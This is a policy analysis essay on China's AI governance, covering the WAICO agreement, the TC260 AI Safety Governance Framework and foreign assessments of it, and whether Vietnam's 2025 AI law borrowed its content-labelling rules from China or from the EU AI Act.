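China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026, less than four months after it was signed (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later the Foreign Ministry said that China was the first country to ratify it and that the organisation was still being set up. So far China has moved faster on WAICO than on a general AI law at home, for which the legislature has set no date.

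The agreement provides for a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out. The Council can admit observers and create working groups. SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO: building AI capacity in developing countries, matching those who need AI technology with those who supply it, and supporting the UN's work. This description gives WAICO no power to inspect companies, approve models or overrule national law. Members would join a forum that offers technical help, and they could keep their existing AI rules or have none.

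Technical standards are the most likely way for Chinese domestic rules to enter WAICO's work. When China first proposed the organisation, Foreign Ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, the communications body of the post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards and making systems work together among WAICO's main functions. China could offer a working group its labelling methods, its agent standards or the Framework's risk classes, all of which are already written. Many other members have few AI standards of their own. They would still have to agree to a common standard and apply it at home, and WAICO has not begun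 that work.

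## What foreign analysts conclude, and whether other countries have copied the rules

Foreign analysts mostly read the Framework as a plan for China's own regulators and standards bodies, though one that other countries may also find useful. They disagree more about why China promotes its approach abroad and how well its rules work. There is little evidence that other countries have copied those rules. Vietnam's AI law has a labelling duty that looks much like China's, but its drafters seem to have taken it from the European Union.

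### Who the Framework is for

Sheehan and Singer asked whether TC260 wrote version 2.0 mainly for foreigners or for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, because the answer affects how much outsiders can learn from it. A document written mainly for foreigners would be part of China's diplomacy. One written for the domestic audience is much more likely to reflect what Chinese experts really think about AI risks and to predict the next standards.

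Sheehan and Singer concluded that the Framework is mainly domestic, though they also found signs of international aims. TC260 published an official English translation, wrote that version 1.0 was meant to promote consensus among governments, and called for countries to share information on new AI threats. But the Framework had already led to Chinese standards, and TC260 asks Chinese regulators to adapt its risk grading to their own sectors. The CAC also released version 2.0 during its annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, where China launched its AI+ International Cooperation Initiative. Sheehan and Singer think the Framework lets China lead by example abroad but isn't a step toward any particular international agreement.

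The standards are the strongest part of this evidence, because a committee that spends months turning a text into Chinese technical standards clearly means to use it at home. The translation and the domestic release are weaker evidence, since translating a document takes little work and one released at a domestic event can still reach foreigners.

Version 3.0 keeps much the same balance between domestic and international aims. China Daily reported that TC260 launched it in Jinan, again at Cybersecurity Week. Cyberspace China still links the series to the Global AI Governance Initiative. TC260 includes a full English text after the Chinese and writes of coordinating domestic and international work. The reference to WAICO gives foreign readers slightly more reason to read it, but the follow-up work is still domestic. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, a trade body, told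 CCTV that industry groups could collect case studies, pass on incident reports, and bring users and security firms together to draft industry and national standards.

In September 2025, Geopolitechs predicted that the CAC would keep to domestic regulation while the planned world organisation, WAICO, represented China and its partners abroad. This has largely held up, since Chinese diplomats rarely mention the CAC's rules when they promote WAICO. Geopolitechs also expected WAICO to become China's main AI safety body, comparable to the government institutes that test models in Britain and the United States. That now looks less likely, because WAICO's stated priorities do not include testing models.

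The European project SESEC was more optimistic about foreign use. Its *China Releases AI Safety Governance Framework* describes version 1.0 as a neutral, adaptable "toolbox" suited to international adoption. The Framework is adaptable, since a government can use its list of risks without adopting China's political system, but its neutrality is harder to accept because it lists other countries' export restrictions as an AI risk. SESEC names no foreign government that had adopted the Framework. The effects it expected were in China, where new standards would follow the Framework's basic elements and AI legislation would later refer to it.

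### Why China promotes its approach

Basu thinks China is trying to spread state control. In this account, China used to gain influence abroad mainly by exporting equipment, such as 5G networks and facial recognition systems. It is now also trying to change the norms and institutions of AI governance to match its authoritarian ones at home. Basu expects China to use WAICO to build agreement among a smaller group of countries and then coordinate their positions at the UN. Exports would increase China's material power, and diplomacy would make its state-centred approach look legitimate.

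But Basu does not think developing countries have fully accepted this vision. They use some Chinese AI products and attend Chinese seminars, but many also see value in human rights safeguards. Basu wrote in May 2026 that these countries had not backed the institutions China proposed. That part is now out of date, because 37 countries besides China had signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July. Signing commits them to very little, though, so Basu's broader point still holds.

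In *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, a study for the Leiden Asia Centre in the Netherlands, Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025) describe a more defensive motive. They argue that China wants to shape global rules in ways that help its own technological development, and that it fears isolation as the United States and its allies restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment. They compare two UN resolutions of 2024, one American and one Chinese. The American one emphasised human rights and fundamental freedoms, while the Chinese one called for an "open, fair, and non-discriminatory business environment", which is clearly in the interest of a country cut off from advanced chips.

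These motives can coexist, and neither makes the technical work on risk worthless. Sheehan and Singer note that leading research labs, universities and companies helped write version 2.0, which proposes "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. They think Beijing may be starting to give real weight to safety talk that had been mostly symbolic. But they also judged in October 2025 that China still put development ahead of managing risk and that its system for evaluating the most serious AI risks was behind America's.

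A foreign company can judge whether the Framework is useful without deciding what Beijing wants from it. Sheehan and Singer compare it with NIST's framework, which is organised around four tasks (govern, map, measure and manage). NIST's framework describes how an organisation should look for risks and deal with them, whereas TC260's starts from a catalogue of risks. A bank in Brazil could search TC260's list for threats to its customer service agent and follow NIST's process to decide who handles them. It would have no reason to adopt China's content controls.

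### How well the rules work

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang makes the most developed criticism of the binding rules in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). She argues that the rules encourage China's AI companies more than they restrain them, although many commentators feared the rules would hold the companies back. Her reason is that Chinese laws also signal what the leadership wants. When seven ministries issue measures that support AI development, local officials, investors and courts act on that signal.

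Zhang points out that the authorities applied the Interim Measures lightly. Eleven companies received approval on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the measures took effect. Lawyers told Zhang that later that year many companies no longer needed a licence before launch and only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. The Beijing Internet Court also helped in November 2023 by giving copyright protection to an image that a user had made with the AI program Stable Diffusion. The presiding judge said that such protection would encourage people to create with AI.

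Zhang sees the benefit as a short-term advantage over competitors in Europe, where regulation is heavier, and in the United States, where lawsuits are common. The danger is that regulators act too late. Zhang noted that the Interim Measures are narrow in scope and that some leading Chinese models had not been rigorously tested for dangerous capabilities. Zhang expects the government to respond forcefully once a crisis is visible, as it did with Covid-19 and the property market, but by then the damage may be hard to reverse.

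Some of this has changed since 2024. The Framework now covers the hazards that Zhang wanted Chinese developers to test for, though only as advice. Liability has also become clearer since Zhang wrote that nobody had yet used the new AI rules to hold a Chinese AI company responsible for an infringement. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion from China's Supreme People's Court that makes providers of generative AI software liable only if they are at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe a greater duty of care as systems become more autonomous, and the standard is harsher for AI with a physical body. Victims now have a clearer route to compensation, though proving fault may be hard when only the company knows how its system works.

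Zhang's argument implies that the text of China's rules is a poor guide to their effect for a country considering them as a model. A government that copied the Interim Measures word for word could end up with a much stricter system if its regulators enforced every clause, or a much weaker one if it lacked the CAC's power over companies. The EU AI Act relies more openly on penalties. Zhang notes that its largest fines reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher.

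Qiao-Franco and van Beek call China's approach "prudent but accommodative" and advise European policymakers to engage with it rather than adopt it. They recommend talks on algorithmic transparency, bias and regulation, and cooperation on technical standards where both sides want safe or compatible products. They suggest research exchanges based on open-source models, and channels for crisis communication about military AI. They also say European governments should consider whether their own restrictions add to China's sense of threat. The Leiden study also suggests approaching Chinese expert bodies, such as a committee on AI security governance under the CAC that brings together 58 organisations.

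This advice still seems fairly sound. The study predicted that China would turn further towards developing countries, and WAICO's membership fits that prediction. Europeans are outside the organisation, so they will find it harder to influence Chinese proposals there. But European companies also face the agent risks in version 3.0, so the two sides share more technical problems than they did in April 2025.

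### Did Vietnam copy China's labelling rule?

Policy diffusion means that one country's rules shape another's. Two governments can also arrive at similar rules separately because they face the same problem, or because both borrowed from a third. Basu argues that internet shutdowns and content blocking, for example, have spread to countries as different as Iran and India mostly for domestic political reasons, and not necessarily because anyone imitated China.

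Comparing Vietnam's AI law with China's labelling rules is a good test of whether other countries have copied China. China adopted labelling rules early, and exact wording is easy to compare. Vietnam should be among the countries most likely to borrow from China because it is a neighbour, is governed by a Communist Party, and has joined WAICO. Its National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026.

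China has required deepfakes to be labelled since January 2023, and its newer labelling rules took effect three months before the Vietnamese vote, so Vietnam's drafters could have used them. They could equally have used the EU AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The European Commission's first draft of that act, from April 2021, already included a duty to disclose deepfakes.

The wording of Vietnam's transparency rules suggests that they draw on the EU's AI Act. Article 11 of the Vietnamese law, in the government's translation (VGP, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, and to put machine-readable marks on generated audio, images and video. Deployers, meaning those who use a system in their work or business, must tell the public about content that could cause confusion and clearly label imitations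 of real people or events. Article 50 of the EU Act divides duties between providers and deployers in much the same way. China's rules differ in also requiring platforms that spread content to check uploads for hidden marks and other signs of AI.

| | China's labelling rules | EU AI Act, Article 50 | Vietnam's AI law, Article 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Providers, online platforms and users | Providers and deployers | Providers and deployers |
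| Machine-readable mark | Yes, in the file's metadata | Yes, including for text | Yes, for audio, images and video |
| Platforms must check uploads | Yes | No | No |
| Artistic works | No special rule | Disclosure must not hamper display or enjoyment | Label must not obstruct display, performance or enjoyment |

The last row is the strongest evidence of borrowing. Any government worried about deepfakes might think of requiring labels, but two drafting teams are unlikely to independently write nearly the same exception in nearly the same words. The law's definition of an AI system is also very close to the EU's, but this is weaker evidence because the EU based its definition on one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

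The government's later decree on carrying out the law does not look like a copy of China's method. Vietnam Law Magazine's *Mandatory labels required for AI-generated content* reports that deployers have had to disclose potentially misleading AI content since May 2026. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins lists metadata, digital signatures and other ways of verifying where content came from as possible machine-readable marks. China also uses metadata, but so do many others, and the decree offers a range of options.

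Officials and lawyers in Vietnam also name other models. Le (2026) writes in *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control* that the law draws on the EU Act, and quotes Tran Van Son, an official in the science and technology ministry, who compared it with the laws of South Korea and Japan. Nong's *Novel provisions in the Law on Artificial Intelligence* finds that the law's risk-based approach "closely resembles" the EU's, and mentions China only in a list of places with AI strategies and rules. Two law firms put it more strongly. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's first standalone AI law* calls the law a clear case of the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules beyond Europe, and Rajah & Tann's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* describes many of its concepts as "lifted" from the EU Act. The drafters had only about three months, which would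 have made an existing foreign text more attractive.

Vietnamese experts, including at least one close to the legislature, knew about China's rules. *Overview of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Issues* (2025), by Lê Bộ Lĩnh, a former deputy secretary-general of the National Assembly, surveys them alongside EU and American rules. *Xây dựng khung pháp lý về trí tuệ nhân tạo* ("Building a legal framework for AI"), by Thái, Nguyễn and Nguyễn, compares the EU, Japan and Britain, but not China, in making recommendations for the law.

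None of these officials, lawyers and scholars names China as the source of the labelling duty. This does not prove that no drafter consulted the Chinese text. Vietnam has territorial disputes with China, so its officials might prefer not to acknowledge Chinese influence. The drafting papers would be better evidence than statements at a press conference. Still, the timing shows only that copying from China was possible, while the wording and the public statements both suggest that the EU is the more likely source.

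### Similar rules without copying

Other parts of the Vietnamese law look more Chinese. Providers must classify their own systems and notify the ministry before launching one with medium or high risk, which resembles China's filing requirement. But Vietnam's requirement depends on the level of risk, while China's depends on a service's ability to influence opinion or mobilise people. Vietnam grades risk partly by sector and by the number of people affected, which match two of the Framework's three factors, but it leaves out the third, the system's level of intelligence. Under the EU Act, the Commission also considers how widely a system is used when it considers adding to the list of high-risk uses.

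Vietnam's AI law most closely resembles China's rules in its political controls. It bans fabricated content that could seriously harm national security or public order, and Le quotes two lawyers who think such broad prohibitions give the authorities extensive power. *AI ambitions test Vietnam's balance between innovation, state control* (Yoo and Dinh, 2025) found that the draft followed the EU's risk-based structure but added tighter state control over data and infrastructure. China may have been an example here, but Vietnam did not need one to punish criticism of its government. In December 2025, before the AI law took effect, it sentenced a Berlin-based journalist in absentia to 17 years in prison for posts against the government, and the indictment cited deepfakes of Vietnam's leaders.

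Similar liability rules don't necessarily mean that one country copied another. Vietnam's law bases liability on fault, according to an AI compliance executive whom Le interviewed, and the Chinese court opinion that Yablonskaya describes does the same for generative software. The Vietnamese law came first, but fault is a very common basis for liability, so the similarity is not good evidence that China's judges copied it. South Korea also requires labels, with fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,400), according to Vietcetera's *Vietnam Is The First South East Asian Country…*. Because China, the EU, South Korea and Vietnam all require some form of labelling, a labelling rule alone is almost no evidence of where a government got the idea.

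### Buying Chinese systems and joining WAICO

A country can use Chinese technology without copying Chinese law. In 2023, Huawei announced a $400 million investment in a Saudi cloud region meant to support government services and AI applications. Saudi Arabia can host those data centres without requiring chatbots to follow "core socialist values". Qiao-Franco and van Beek observe that many developing countries combine Chinese hardware with American software and protect their independence from both countries.

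WAICO membership is no better as evidence that a country copied China's rules. Vietnam signed the agreement at the end of July 2026, almost five months after its AI law took effect, so joining cannot explain the law.

Some of China's rules can nevertheless take effect abroad through Chinese products, even if no foreign parliament adopts them. Basu warns that a Chinese language model might censor subjects such as the right to protest wherever people use it. Sheehan and Singer likewise expect Chinese technical standards to have global effects because Chinese companies build so much AI. A developer that changes a model to meet a standard in China may sell the same version in Nairobi or Jakarta. Buyers there would get the safety improvements and might also get the political restrictions, unless they test for them or retrain the model.
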